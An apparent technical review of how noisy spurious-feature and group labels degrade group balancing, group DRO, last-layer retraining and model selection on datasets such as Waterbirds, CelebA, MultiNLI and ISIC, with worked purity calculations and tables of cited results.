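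The assumption about group sizes in the data also fails in CelebA. Men make up 6% of the blond class, while men and women are nearly equally common in the non-blond class. Errors in the gender labels can therefore ruin the balance between men and women in the blond class but barely affect it in the non-blond class. The share formula still works when applied to each class separately, with true minority images getting (1 − α + β)/2 of their class's weight.

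Unlimited data is a strong assumption for last-layer retraining. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) study the case where the number of images is not much larger than the number of features. They balance classes rather than groups, and find that well-chosen weights beat downsampling by a margin that grows as data becomes scarcer. Half of CelebA's validation set is about 9,900 images, for a last layer with 2,048 features. Downsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves about 364 images in total, so there is little reason to expect weighting and downsampling to perform equally well there.

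The same paper finds that weights based on class frequency are too small when data is limited. If a class makes up 20% of the data and there are five images per feature, the usual method gives its images 4 times the weight of the other class's images, but the best weight is 7 times. Noise in spurious-feature labels makes the calculated weights of minority images even smaller.

### One-sided errors

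Symmetric noise combines two kinds of error with very different effects. The next table separates them for one class of 5,000 images, 200 of them minority, with error rates of 10%. The last three rows show the effect of rechecking some labels.

| Errors | Images labelled minority | Truly minority | Purity | True minority share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only missed minority images | 180 | 180 | 100% | 25.1% |
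| Only false minority labels | 680 | 200 | 29% | 7.4% |
| Both | 660 | 180 | 27% | 6.9% |
| Both, then a perfect recheck of images labelled minority | 180 | 180 | 100% | 25.1% |
| Both, then a recheck of the same images with 10% errors | 210 | 162 | 77% | 19.5% |
| Both, then a perfect recheck of as many random images | 599 | 183 | 30% | 7.7% |

False minority labels cause nearly all the damage to balance. Missing a tenth of the minority images only makes the group slightly smaller, and the images still labelled minority are the right ones to upweight. A classifier fitted to fewer images is less reliable, though, and losing even a few matters in a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land.

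A doubtful image should therefore go into the majority group of its class. A researcher with three labels per image could count an image as minority only if all three annotators agree. If each annotator is independently wrong 10% of the time, this rule keeps 146 of the 200 minority images and admits about 5 false ones, which gives a true minority share of 24.5% after balancing. An ordinary majority vote keeps 194 but admits 134 false ones, which lowers the share to 14.8%.

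The effect of overlooking a spurious feature depends on whether that feature is usual for the class. Suppose annotators miss a tenth of the water backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set and make no other mistakes. Water is unusual for landbirds, so they would miss about 18 of the 184 minority images, but every image they labelled as minority would be correct. Water is usual for waterbirds, so about 106 waterbirds on water would be wrongly grouped with the 56 on land, and only 35% of the images labelled as minority would be correct. An instruction such as "if in doubt, say there is no water" would therefore help with landbirds but do harm with waterbirds.

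Medical images have the same problem. If most pneumothorax patients in a collection have a chest drain, every drain that annotators overlook in these patients wrongly adds an image to the group "pneumothorax without a drain", which balancing is meant to strengthen. In CelebA, if the rough estimate that 690 of the 1,387 "blond men" are women is right, the group's purity is about 50%.

### Rechecking only the minority labels

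A researcher can repair most of the harm from wrong labels without relabelling the whole dataset, because false minority labels cause most of it. At 10% noise, the two labelled minority groups together contain 1,320 of the 10,000 images, or about 13%. If a careful expert checks these and moves the false ones back to their majority groups, the true share of each minority group rises from 6.9% to 25.1%. The 40 minority images mislabelled as majority stay mislabelled, but they make up less than half a percent of the images with majority labels.

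Spending the same effort on 1,320 random images would raise the share only to 7.7% and leave 87% of the errors uncorrected. Most of the errors corrected would still be false minority labels, because those are the most common kind.

The expert does not have to be perfect. A second annotator who also mislabels 10% of images, independently of the first, would raise purity from 27% to 77%, and a third who checked the remaining 210 images per class would raise it to 97%. Each round would also wrongly discard a tenth of the true minority images. In a similar procedure, Neuhaus and colleagues had a second labeller review only the features that the first had marked spurious.

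*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) tests a method that learns from a small set of images with group labels and a larger set without them. Wrong class labels on up to 40% of the larger set lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, so the paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the small set. The experiment did not include wrong spurious-feature labels, but similar reasoning suggests that accuracy matters most in the labels used to decide which images get extra weight.

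### Dilution in group DRO

Group DRO, which trains on whichever group has the highest loss, relies on the labels in a different way. Sagawa and colleagues assume that the group of every training image is known. If some images are in the wrong groups, the loss that the algorithm computes for a labelled minority group is a mixture:

purity × (loss on true minority images) + (1 − purity) × (loss on majority images).

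Suppose a partly trained model has an average loss of 1.5 on minority images and 0.1 on majority images. If only 27% of the images labelled as minority really are minority images, that labelled group has an average loss of 0.48, while the labelled majority group stays close to 0.1. The algorithm still gives more weight to the labelled minority group, but the gap in loss that drives the weights falls from 1.4 to about 0.4. Of the images it emphasises, 73% are majority images that the model already handles well.

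Group DRO can partly compensate because it adjusts the group weights during training. If the labelled minority group keeps the higher loss, its weight keeps growing until, in the limit, it has all the weight in its class. True minority images then get 27% of that weight, compared with about 14% under group balancing with the same labels. Equal influence would require 50%, which no choice of group weights can achieve once purity is below 50%. At 1% noise, where purity is 80%, the labelled minority group needs about 62% of its class's weight to achieve equal influence.

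This comparison applies most directly to refitting a last layer. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate local minima, the group DRO solution is among the best models for some fixed weighting of the groups. They also give a counterexample for non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks. Label errors can also weaken their correction for small groups, which adds C/√n_g to a group's loss. If errors increase the apparent number of waterbirds on land from 56 to 106, the added term shrinks by 27%.

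Wrong class labels can make group DRO give extra weight to a group that does not need it, whereas wrong spurious-feature labels hide part of the loss of a group that needs more weight. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) simulated two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the class labels flipped in one of the large groups. The model could not fit the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed highest and group DRO ended up training on it alone, at the expense of the real minority.

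Good results on the labelled groups are also a weak guarantee for the true ones. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) prove a bound for fairness criteria based on rates, such as the share of positive predictions in a group. A model that meets such a criterion on a labelled group can violate it on the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. The paper also shows that this distance is at most the error rate within the true group if the two groups are the same size.

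The example with 10% noise does not meet the condition about size, because the labelled group is 3.3 times as large as the true one. The violation may therefore exceed 10 percentage points, even though the error rate within the minority group is only 10%. The composition of the labelled group guarantees only that the violation is at most 73 points, the share of its images that do not belong there.

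### Errors on ambiguous images

The accuracy and loss calculations above assume that the misplaced images are a random sample of the group they came from. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting class labels, distinguishes completely random errors from errors that depend on the class and errors that depend on both the class and the image. Spurious-feature labels can have this third kind of error, for example when annotators disagree mainly about lakes that reflect trees.

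Suppose a tenth of the images in each group are ambiguous, and annotators guess on these and label the rest correctly. The overall error rate is then 5%, and with π₀ = 2% the purity is 44%, as in the first table. But all the images wrongly labeled as minority are now ambiguous, and their effect on training depends on what the network's features respond to.

Putting a waterbird on a tree-lined lake in the group "waterbirds on land" may do little harm. If the lake produces nearly the same features as a forest, upweighting the image teaches the classifier that waterbirds can appear in land-like scenes, which is the purpose of balancing. If an annotator presses the wrong key and puts a waterbird on the open sea in the same group, upweighting that image strengthens the link between water and waterbirds. Errors clustered on ambiguous images should therefore reduce accuracy less than random errors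 at the same purity.

The reverse can happen when a network detects something that people overlook. If annotators mark faint chest drains as absent, balancing upweights pneumothorax images with faint drains as examples of "pneumothorax without a drain". Patients without a pneumothorax rarely have a drain, so the model can still lower its loss by looking for faint ones, and the shortcut survives for all the drains that people find hard to see. If the errors were random, the upweighted group would contain a mix of faint and obvious drains, and the correctly labelled images would provide some counterexamples to the shortcut at every level of visibility. An experiment could test both predictions by comparing random and clustered errors at the same purity.

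*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tested class-label errors concentrated in the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. The results suggest that correcting a label by comparing it with the labels of similar images becomes unreliable when errors are concentrated this way. Spurious-feature labels could have the same problem. If annotators misjudge a lake in one image, the most similar images show other lakes that they probably misjudged too.

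Human rechecking also helps less when images are ambiguous. Suppose a second annotator rechecks the images labelled minority. If all errors are random and both annotators have a 5% error rate, purity rises from 44% to 94%. If the errors are all on ambiguous images and the second annotator also guesses on them, purity rises only to 61%. If the second annotator labels each ambiguous image the same way as the first, purity stays at 44%.

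Letting the second annotator discard images works better than forcing a decision. In this example, removing every ambiguous image from the labelled minority group leaves 180 images per class, all correctly labelled. The model then trains less on mixed backgrounds, because the upweighted images are all clear cases, but the balance between the groups is almost exactly what the researcher intended.

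## How much worst-group accuracy is lost in experiments?

When researchers flip 20% of the spurious-feature labels at random, worst-group accuracy falls by about 7 percentage points on CelebA, 8 on the text dataset MultiNLI and 10 on skin-cancer images. It hardly changes on Waterbirds, but only because even correct labels made no difference there. The two studies behind these figures flipped labels by computer instead of using labels from people who disagreed, and both kept most of the network fixed.

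### Random flips in last-layer retraining

Stromberg and colleagues tested group downsampling and upweighting on CelebA, Waterbirds, CMNIST, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CMNIST consists of coloured handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and 90% of the images in each class have that class's colour. In MultiNLI, the model predicts whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the model classifies comments from news websites as toxic or civil, and the spurious feature is a mention of a minority identity.

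For each dataset, they first trained a network on the training set without using spurious-feature labels. They then divided the validation set in half. They randomly flipped 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the spurious-feature labels in one half and refitted the last layer on that half. They used the other half, with its original labels, to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights. They left all class labels unchanged and averaged the results over ten random sets of flips.

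The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column is for balancing only the classes, which requires no spurious-feature labels.

| Dataset | Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Classes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | downsampling | 86.1 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 74.5 |
| CelebA | upweighting | 86.1 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 73.9 |
| MultiNLI | downsampling | 73.2 | 68.0 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 65.3 | 65.5 |
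| MultiNLI | upweighting | 74.3 | 69.2 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 65.1 |
| CMNIST | downsampling | 95.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 91.5 |
| CMNIST | upweighting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Waterbirds | downsampling | 92.1 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds | upweighting | 90.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| CivilComments | downsampling | 80.7 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 |
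| CivilComments | upweighting | 81.1 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 80.8 | 80.7 | 81.5 |

(The figures come from the version of the paper published in December 2024.)

Downsampling and upweighting lose similar amounts of worst-group accuracy, as the theory predicts, although these experiments used limited data and a different loss function from the one in the proof.

The last column shows roughly how far accuracy could fall if the labels got worse. Completely random spurious-feature labels would split each class into two similar halves, so group balancing would only balance the classes. For CelebA, worst-group accuracy would then be about 74%, well above the 44.3% that Stromberg and colleagues got from refitting the last layer with no balancing. In their theorem, accuracy falls to the level of standard training because they assume that the classes are equally common, so standard training is already class-balanced.

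### Smaller minorities lose more

The difference between the first and last columns shows how much correct spurious-feature labels improve on class balancing. On CelebA this benefit is about 12 points, and 20% noise removes roughly 60% of it. The next table compares this loss with the purity of the labelled minority groups, calculated from group sizes in the validation sets. For each dataset, it uses the minority group that is smallest relative to its class.

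| Dataset | Minority group | Share of its class | Purity at 5% noise | Purity at 20% noise | Benefit lost at 5% noise | Benefit lost at 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | digits 0–4 in the rarer colour | 9.8% | 67% | 30% | 18–23% | 61–64% |
| CelebA | blond men | 6.0% | 55% | 20% | 17–29% | 60–63% |
| MultiNLI | implied sentences with a negation | 2.2% | 30% | 8% | 55–68% | 91–102% |

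On MultiNLI, 5% noise removes more than half of the benefit, and 10% removes nearly all of it. We would expect this from the purity formula because the minority group is so small. The three datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that group size is the cause.

Worst-group accuracy falls more slowly than balance does. With correct labels, balancing gives blond men half of the blond class's weight. Their true share drops to 27% at 5% noise and 11% at 20% noise. Yet the first 5% of noise lowers worst-group accuracy by only 2.0 points with downsampling and 3.6 with upweighting. This is probably partly because the network's features already separate blond from non-blond hair fairly well, so the last layer doesn't need exact balance.

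Noise may also help downsampling by leaving more images to train on. With correct labels, downsampling leaves about 364 images, 91 of them blond men. At 20% noise, about 360 images are labelled as blond men, so about 1,440 images remain. Only about 78 of those are actually blond men, and the rest come from the other groups.

### How precise are the CelebA results?

The standard deviation across runs on CelebA was between 0.8 and 2.0 points for downsampling and at most 1.0 for upweighting. Every run used the same test images, so these numbers reflect only the randomness of the flips and of training. With unaltered labels, upweighting reached 86.1%, which is 155 of the 180 blond men in the test set. At 20% noise, the average is about 142, so the loss of 7.4 points comes from about 13 men. A different sample of 180 men could easily change either accuracy by two or three points, though the difference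 between them would probably change less because both are measured on the same men.

A second set of CelebA downsampling runs in the same paper gave lower worst-group accuracy, at 84.1% with unaltered labels, 76.4% at 10% noise and 76.9% at 20%. The total loss is again about 7 points, but the two sets differ by 6.6 points at 10% noise, which Stromberg and colleagues do not explain. The overall decline is therefore more trustworthy than the accuracy at any intermediate noise level.

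The second set of experiments tested the averaging step in the original method of Kirichenko and colleagues. Averaging over ten random selections of images raised accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3% with unaltered labels, but only from 76.9% to 77.3% with 20% noise. The noise therefore lowered accuracy by 10 points with averaging and by 7 without it. Averaging makes the result depend less on which images the downsampling keeps, but all ten selections come from the same wrongly labelled groups.

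These experiments are a favourable case because they tune on original labels, which someone with only noisy labels could not do. The tuning half has original labels for about 9,900 CelebA images, including about as many blond men as the retraining half, so a researcher who had these labels could retrain on them and ignore the noisy ones. The design is still useful because it separates the effect of noise in retraining from its effect in tuning.

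### Why Waterbirds hardly changes

The Waterbirds validation set, which Stromberg and colleagues used for retraining, has half of each class on each background, so random label flips leave the balance intact. Balancing only the classes gives 91.4% worst-group accuracy, about as much as balancing the groups with perfect labels, so there is little benefit for wrong labels to remove.

The result therefore does not show that Waterbirds is resistant to noise. The experiments don't test balancing the much less even training set at 10% noise, where only about a third of the images labelled as waterbirds on land would actually show waterbirds on land.

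CivilComments looks robust for a similar reason. Its comments are split fairly evenly between those that mention a minority identity and those that don't, but most comments are civil. Balancing the classes raises worst-group accuracy from 58.6% to about 81.5%, and using spurious-feature labels doesn't raise it further. Of the five datasets, only CelebA, MultiNLI and CMNIST can be used to measure how much harm noise in these labels does.

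### Rulers in skin-cancer images

Nadir and colleagues tested noise with a different method, SpurCon, on ISIC 2020, a collection of skin images labeled benign or malignant. The spurious feature is a ruler in the picture. SpurCon trains a small network on the features of a fixed, pretrained one. It pulls images of the same class closer together, most strongly when they come from the same patient but have different ruler labels. A logistic regression then classifies the new features, giving extra weight to small groups.

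SpurCon needs an expert to label only 40 images, ten from each combination of diagnosis and ruler. It averages the features of the 20 images with a ruler and of the 20 without, then gives every other image the label of the closer average. To introduce errors, Nadir and colleagues flipped either some of the expert's labels before this step or some of the labels SpurCon assigned after it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, in percent.

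| Spurious-feature labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65.0 ± 3.8 | 80.3 ± 0.9 |
| 10% of expert labels wrong | 64.0 ± 4.7 | 80.3 ± 1.3 |
| 20% of expert labels wrong | 58.9 ± 4.6 | 79.2 ± 1.9 |
| 10% of propagated labels flipped | 60.8 ± 3.8 | 81.2 ± 1.9 |
| 20% of propagated labels flipped | 54.7 ± 4.2 | 80.0 ± 1.3 |
| Baseline, unaltered labels | 58.6 | 74.8 |

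The baseline is a logistic regression on the original features, also with extra weight for small groups. Nadir and colleagues write in their caption that their method stays above this baseline under moderate corruption. That isn't true when 20% of the propagated labels are flipped, since their method reaches 54.7% and the baseline 58.6%. With 20% of the expert labels wrong, the difference of 0.3 points is far too small to count as an advantage. But the baseline always used the unaltered labels, and it might also have done worse with corrupted ones.

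With only five runs per row, small differences such as the drop from 65.0% to 64.0% could easily be due to chance. The drop from 65.0% to 54.7% is unlikely to be, since it is about four times its standard error. Average accuracy stays between 79% and 81% throughout, so that column alone does not show the drop in worst-group accuracy.

The malignant groups in the test set are also small. There are 88 malignant images without a ruler and 27 with one, compared with 5,605 benign images without a ruler and 625 with one. In the smallest group, one image changes accuracy by 3.7 points. Nadir and colleagues do not report which group did worst. For the baseline, it must have been one of the benign groups, because no whole number of correctly classified images out of 27 or 88 gives 58.6%. For SpurCon, it could have been any of the four, and it may have differed between runs.

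### Why errors by the expert do less harm

Suppose the expert mislabels 20% of the images in each group. The "ruler" average then comes from 16 images with a ruler and 4 without, and the "no ruler" average from 4 with and 16 without. This moves the two averages towards each other, but most images are still closer to the same average as before, so most propagated labels stay the same. Accuracy still fell by 6 points, possibly because with so few images it matters which ones the expert mislabels.

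This protection depends on errors in both directions. If the expert only overlooked rulers, the "no ruler" average would move while the "ruler" average would still include only images with rulers, and more images would be labeled "no ruler". The experiment flipped the same percentage of labels in every group, so it did not test errors in only one direction.

There is no such protection when the propagated labels are flipped. Before the flips, 4,198 of the benign training and validation images have a ruler label and 21,683 do not. Flipping 20% of each removes about 840 images from the ruler group and adds about 4,340, so more than half of the images in the resulting ruler group are there only because of the flips.

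The unaltered labels already contained many errors. They mark 4,357 of the training and validation images as showing a ruler, but according to the metadata only 3,378 do, so at least 22% of the "ruler" labels must be wrong. Nadir and colleagues report an AUC of 80.9% for these labels. If they calculated it from the final yes-or-no labels, about 11% of all the labels are wrong and only about 55% of the "ruler" labels are right. The 10-point drop came from adding further errors to these labels, so the drop relative to perfect labels could be larger.

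### How do random flips compare with real disagreement?

If two annotators make independent, symmetric errors, the error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% in these experiments correspond to agreement on 90.5%, 82% and 68% of images. The two people who labelled CelebA for Wu and colleagues agreed on gender in 97.7% of images, implying an error rate of 1.2%. If gender labels were flipped at random at that rate, 84% of the images labelled as blond men would actually show blond men. Judging by the losses at 5% noise, worst-group accuracy would fall by about one point. The annotators agreed on lipstick in 86.7% of images, implying an error rate of about 7%, which is well within the range that Stromberg and colleagues tested.

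Real errors can do more damage than this calculation suggests. Wu and colleagues found that CelebA's gender labels were wrong mainly on images labelled male. Half of the "blond men" in the training set could be women, by the rough estimate given earlier. Making the group that impure with random flips would require flipping about 6% of the gender labels, which is three times the audit's overall error rate of about 2%.

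That estimate also affects how to read the CelebA results, because the "0%" column uses the dataset's own unverified labels. If the validation set has the same problem that the training set may have, one group was already half mislabeled before the experiment added random errors. The experiment measures the worst-group accuracy lost to the added errors, and the loss from errors already in CelebA remains unknown.

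A second annotator would also change some class labels. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on blond hair more than four times as often as on gender, but the experiments kept every class label fixed. Stromberg and colleagues studied one kind of error at a time and left the combination to future work. Random flips also don't reproduce people's tendency to make mistakes on the same difficult images, which could make real errors more or less harmful than random ones.

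Neither study used noisy group labels to train a whole network. When group DRO trains a whole network, as in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, the spurious-feature labels affect every layer, so label errors could change which features the network learns as well as how the last layer combines them. Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which most of the harm from noisy training data came from a poor final classifier. If this also holds for errors in group labels, the losses from training a whole network may be similar to those above, but these experiments can't confirm it.

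The two studies therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost when annotators disagree. Wu and colleagues measured how often people disagree about CelebA but did not retrain a classifier on each person's labels, and their 1,000 random images would contain only about nine blond men. Nearly all the imbalance is among the roughly 1,530 images labelled blond in the half of the validation set used for retraining. At five seconds per image, an annotator could label gender in these images in about two hours. Researchers could then retrain the last layer on each annotator's labels, and again on carefully checked labels with the same number flipped at random in each group. Because the number of errors would match, any difference in worst-group accuracy would come from which images the annotators mislabelled.

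## What happens when the tuning and test labels are wrong?

Stromberg and colleagues flipped only the labels they used for retraining, and kept the original ones for tuning and testing. But a wrong label in the test set puts an image in the wrong group when the researcher computes worst-group accuracy, so the model's score can be far too high, even if training never used a spurious-feature label. Wrong labels in the validation set can lead the researcher to choose the wrong model.

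### How label errors hide a failure

The CelebA test set has 180 blond men and 2,480 blond women. With standard training, LaBonte and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 44.1% on CelebA. Suppose a similar model classifies 44% of the blond men and 95% of the blond women correctly, and 10% of the gender labels flip at random. The group labelled "blond men" then contains 162 men and 248 women, and its measured accuracy is

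(162 × 0.44 + 248 × 0.95) / 410 = 75%.

The researcher would report 75% for a model that misclassifies more than half of all blond men.

In general, if q is the purity of the labelled group, the measured accuracy exceeds the true one by

(1 − q) × (accuracy on the majority group − accuracy on the minority group).

The overstatement is therefore largest for models that rely most on the spurious feature. The table compares the biased model with a robust one that correctly classifies 87% of blond men and 91% of blond women. The last column applies the biased model's two accuracies to waterbirds on land and on water.

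| Labels flipped | Men among labelled "blond men" | Biased model, measured | Robust model, measured | Biased model on Waterbirds, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 44.0% | 87.0% | 44.0% |
| 1% | 88% | 50.2% | 87.5% | 44.5% |
| 5% | 58% | 65.4% | 88.7% | 46.6% |
| 10% | 40% | 74.8% | 89.4% | 49.1% |
| 20% | 23% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 54.2% |

At 10% label noise, the difference between the two CelebA models shrinks from 43 points to less than 15. Testing on such labels would make the robust method look like a modest improvement.

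Label errors affect Waterbirds far less because its test set has 642 waterbirds on each background. Flipping 10% of the background labels moves about 64 of these images each way, so 90% of the images labelled "waterbirds on land" still belong there. The share would be similar, at 91%, if annotators mistook a tenth of the water backgrounds for land and made no other mistakes.

### When label errors and model errors coincide

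These calculations assume that, within each true group, label errors are independent of the model's errors. For example, the model must be as accurate on blond women whom annotators mistake for men as on other blond women. Each labelled group is a mixture of true groups from the same class, so under this assumption its expected accuracy can't be lower than the true worst-group accuracy.

The assumption may well fail in practice. Annotators might mistake women with short hair for men, and a model that relies on gender might treat the same women as men and call them non-blond. If the model got only 60% of the mislabelled women right, the measured accuracy in the first example would be 54% instead of 75%. Labelling errors can also make the score too low. Suppose the model gets 79 of the 180 blond men right (44%), and annotators mislabel 18 long-haired men among those 79 as women. The score for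 the remaining men is then 61 out of 162, or 38%.

This uncertainty also affects results on CelebA's original labels. The rough estimate that half of the "blond men" in the training set are women, based on the audit by Wu and colleagues, gives about 66 women among the 180 in the test set. If a model scores 44% on this group and gets 95% of the mislabelled women right, it would be right on only about 14% of the actual men. If it does equally badly on the women and the men, its accuracy is 44% on each. Checking the 180 images would replace the estimate of 66 with a real count.

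### How precise is a score from 180 images?

Even with perfect labels, 180 images give an imprecise estimate. For an observed accuracy a on n images, a standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

A model that gets 79 of the 180 blond men right has an accuracy of 43.9%, with an interval from 37% to 51%. One that gets 157 right has an accuracy of 87.2%, with an interval from 82% to 91%. These intervals treat the 180 men as a random sample of the blond men on whom someone might use the model.

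Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, but small differences still mean little. Suppose one model gets 157 men right and another gets 151, and they differ on 20 men, with the first model right on 13 and the second on 7. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 26% of the time. So the 3.3-point difference, which would normally be reported as an improvement, could easily be due to chance.

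A few wrong labels can change a score almost as much as sampling error. If ten blond women are mislabeled as men and counted with the 180 men, the biased model's score rises from 43.9% to about 46.6%. With twenty, which is less than 1% of the blond women in the test set, it rises to 49%. The robust model's score would barely change.

Collecting more images with the same rate of label errors narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias. With 10% of labels flipped, the interval around the measured 75% runs from 70% to 79%, far above the true 44%.

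A researcher who knows the error rate can use the purity to correct the score. But this divides the sampling error by the purity, which raises the standard error in this example from 3.7 points to about 5.5. Rechecking the 410 images labelled "blond men" is better. This takes about 35 minutes at five seconds per image, and it leaves the 162 men whom the annotators labelled correctly. If the annotators missed the other 18 blond men at random, accuracy on the 162 is an unbiased estimate.

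### How noisy tuning labels select the wrong model

Label errors in the validation set raise the measured worst-group accuracy of biased models most. When researchers tune by that score, the errors can change how the models rank.

Suppose a model becomes better at classifying blond women as training continues, but worse at classifying blond men. The CelebA validation set has 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women. The table shows what a researcher would measure on the images labelled "blond men", assuming the non-blond groups score higher.

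| Stopping point | True accuracy, men | True accuracy, women | Measured, 5% of labels flipped | Measured, 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 85% | 79.5% | 81.4% |
| Late | 60% | 95% | 75.9% | 82.3% |

With 5% label noise, the researcher still chooses the early stopping point. With 10%, the late stopping point scores slightly better on the noisy labels, and choosing it lowers true worst-group accuracy by 15 points. The late point scores better when (1 − q) times its gain on women exceeds q times its loss on men.

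Sampling error makes the choice even harder. If half of the validation set is used for last-layer retraining, only about 91 blond men are left for tuning. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is 3.7 points, so a setting that is really two points better could easily score lower.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with the spurious correlation kept in the validation set, so minority images were as scarce there as in a realistic medical collection. They concluded that this scarcity made model selection unreliable, and they point out that earlier evaluations often had plenty of minority images for tuning. They also tried labels from SpRAy, which groups images by clustering heatmaps of what the model relied on, but it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. A researcher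 who had to use SpRAy labels on such a validation set would be tuning with few minority images and unreliable labels.

### Methods that avoid group labels only in training

Papers often describe a method as needing no group labels when it avoids them only in training. *Just Train Twice* assumes a small validation set with group labels for tuning. LaBonte and colleagues' selective last-layer finetuning also uses group labels to choose its settings. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, using worst-group accuracy on the validation set to tune their method and decide when to stop training.

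Tuning with group labels is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used them to select the final version of every method it compared, including methods designed to work without group labels. In October 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* listed seven methods, including its own, that use group labels from the validation set but not from the training set. Its own method uses these labels both for tuning and to weight training images by their similarity to validation images from minority groups.

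Some of these methods need very few labels. Qiu and colleagues got nearly their full improvement on Waterbirds with five labelled validation images. LaBonte and colleagues report that their method still works well with 1% of the labels, which is 6 images for Waterbirds and 99 for CelebA. Five or six images are too few to measure worst-group accuracy, so these results show that the methods do reasonably well with almost any setting. Qiu and colleagues confirmed this directly for automatic feature reweighting on Waterbirds, where every value they tried for its main setting beat standard training by a wide margin.

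A method that hardly depends on tuning should also be safe from errors in the tuning labels, but these experiments only reduced the number of labels, without adding errors to them. A researcher with half an hour to annotate images would probably do better to label a hundred carefully than a thousand hastily.

LaBonte and colleagues ran class-balanced last-layer retraining with fixed settings, so they needed no group labels even for tuning. It reached 92.6% on Waterbirds but only 73.7% on CelebA, where their finetuning method reached 83.9%. The two methods also train on different images, so tuning may not explain the ten-point difference.

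### Tuning without any group labels

The simplest alternative is to choose the model with the highest average validation accuracy, but this works badly. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 datasets. For six of the datasets, they compared rules for when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that always stops at the best point.

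| Rule for stopping | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the model's worst class, so it requires only class labels. It also gives a rough estimate of the harm that random errors in the tuning labels could do, because worst-group accuracy becomes worst-class accuracy when the spurious-feature labels are completely random. Very noisy tuning labels should therefore reduce accuracy by about the amount in the first row of the table, as long as the errors are random and the groups are large enough to limit sampling error. For CelebA, that loss is 5 points on average, compared with 15 in the stopping-point example, but it varied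 a lot between models, with a spread of 6.3 points.

Some methods also depend on tuning more than the averages show. When Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-class accuracy, *Just Train Twice* scored 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 57.6% for standard training. Its published score with group-labelled tuning is 81.1%, though differences in implementation may explain part of the gap. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) likewise reports that many methods that infer groups do worse than standard training on CelebA when average accuracy is used to decide when to stop training. It took those baseline results from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, so they aren't independent confirmation.

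A model can also divide the validation images into groups. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, used a standard model's predictions to split each class into two "environments" on which the model behaves as differently as possible. They then chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst environment. To isolate the effect of the tuning labels, they also ran the same training method with true group labels for tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

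| Tuning labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 89.4 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 83.5 ± 1.7 |
| Inferred environments | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 0.9 |

The differences are too small to favour either kind of label. On CelebA, 0.7 points corresponds to about one photo of a blond man. But the larger spread on Waterbirds suggests that tuning with inferred environments sometimes selects a worse model.

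The environments were a crude substitute for group labels. On average over the datasets with spurious correlations, the minority group's share differed by only 28.7 percentage points between the two environments of a class. Gender labels with 10% random errors would separate blond men from blond women slightly better, because 36% of the validation images labelled "blond men" would show men, and under 1% of those labelled "blond women" would. So tuning can probably tolerate a fair amount of random noise, at least for this training method, and a reversal like the one in the stopping-point example may be uncommon.

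Inferring environments works only if the model's predictions reveal the groups. In CivilComments, the minority share of the rarer class differed by 0.8 points between environments. In MultiNLI, the minority share differed by 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the classes. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore treat both datasets as outside the method's scope.

Accurate tuning labels can also mislead if they cover only one of several spurious features. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset in which each image had a small picture attached, and the picture's colour and style were both spurious features. They provided tuning labels only for style. Their method did better on groups defined by both features when tuned on inferred environments than when tuned on the correct style labels. Two annotators could agree on the style of every picture without noticing that colour was also spurious.

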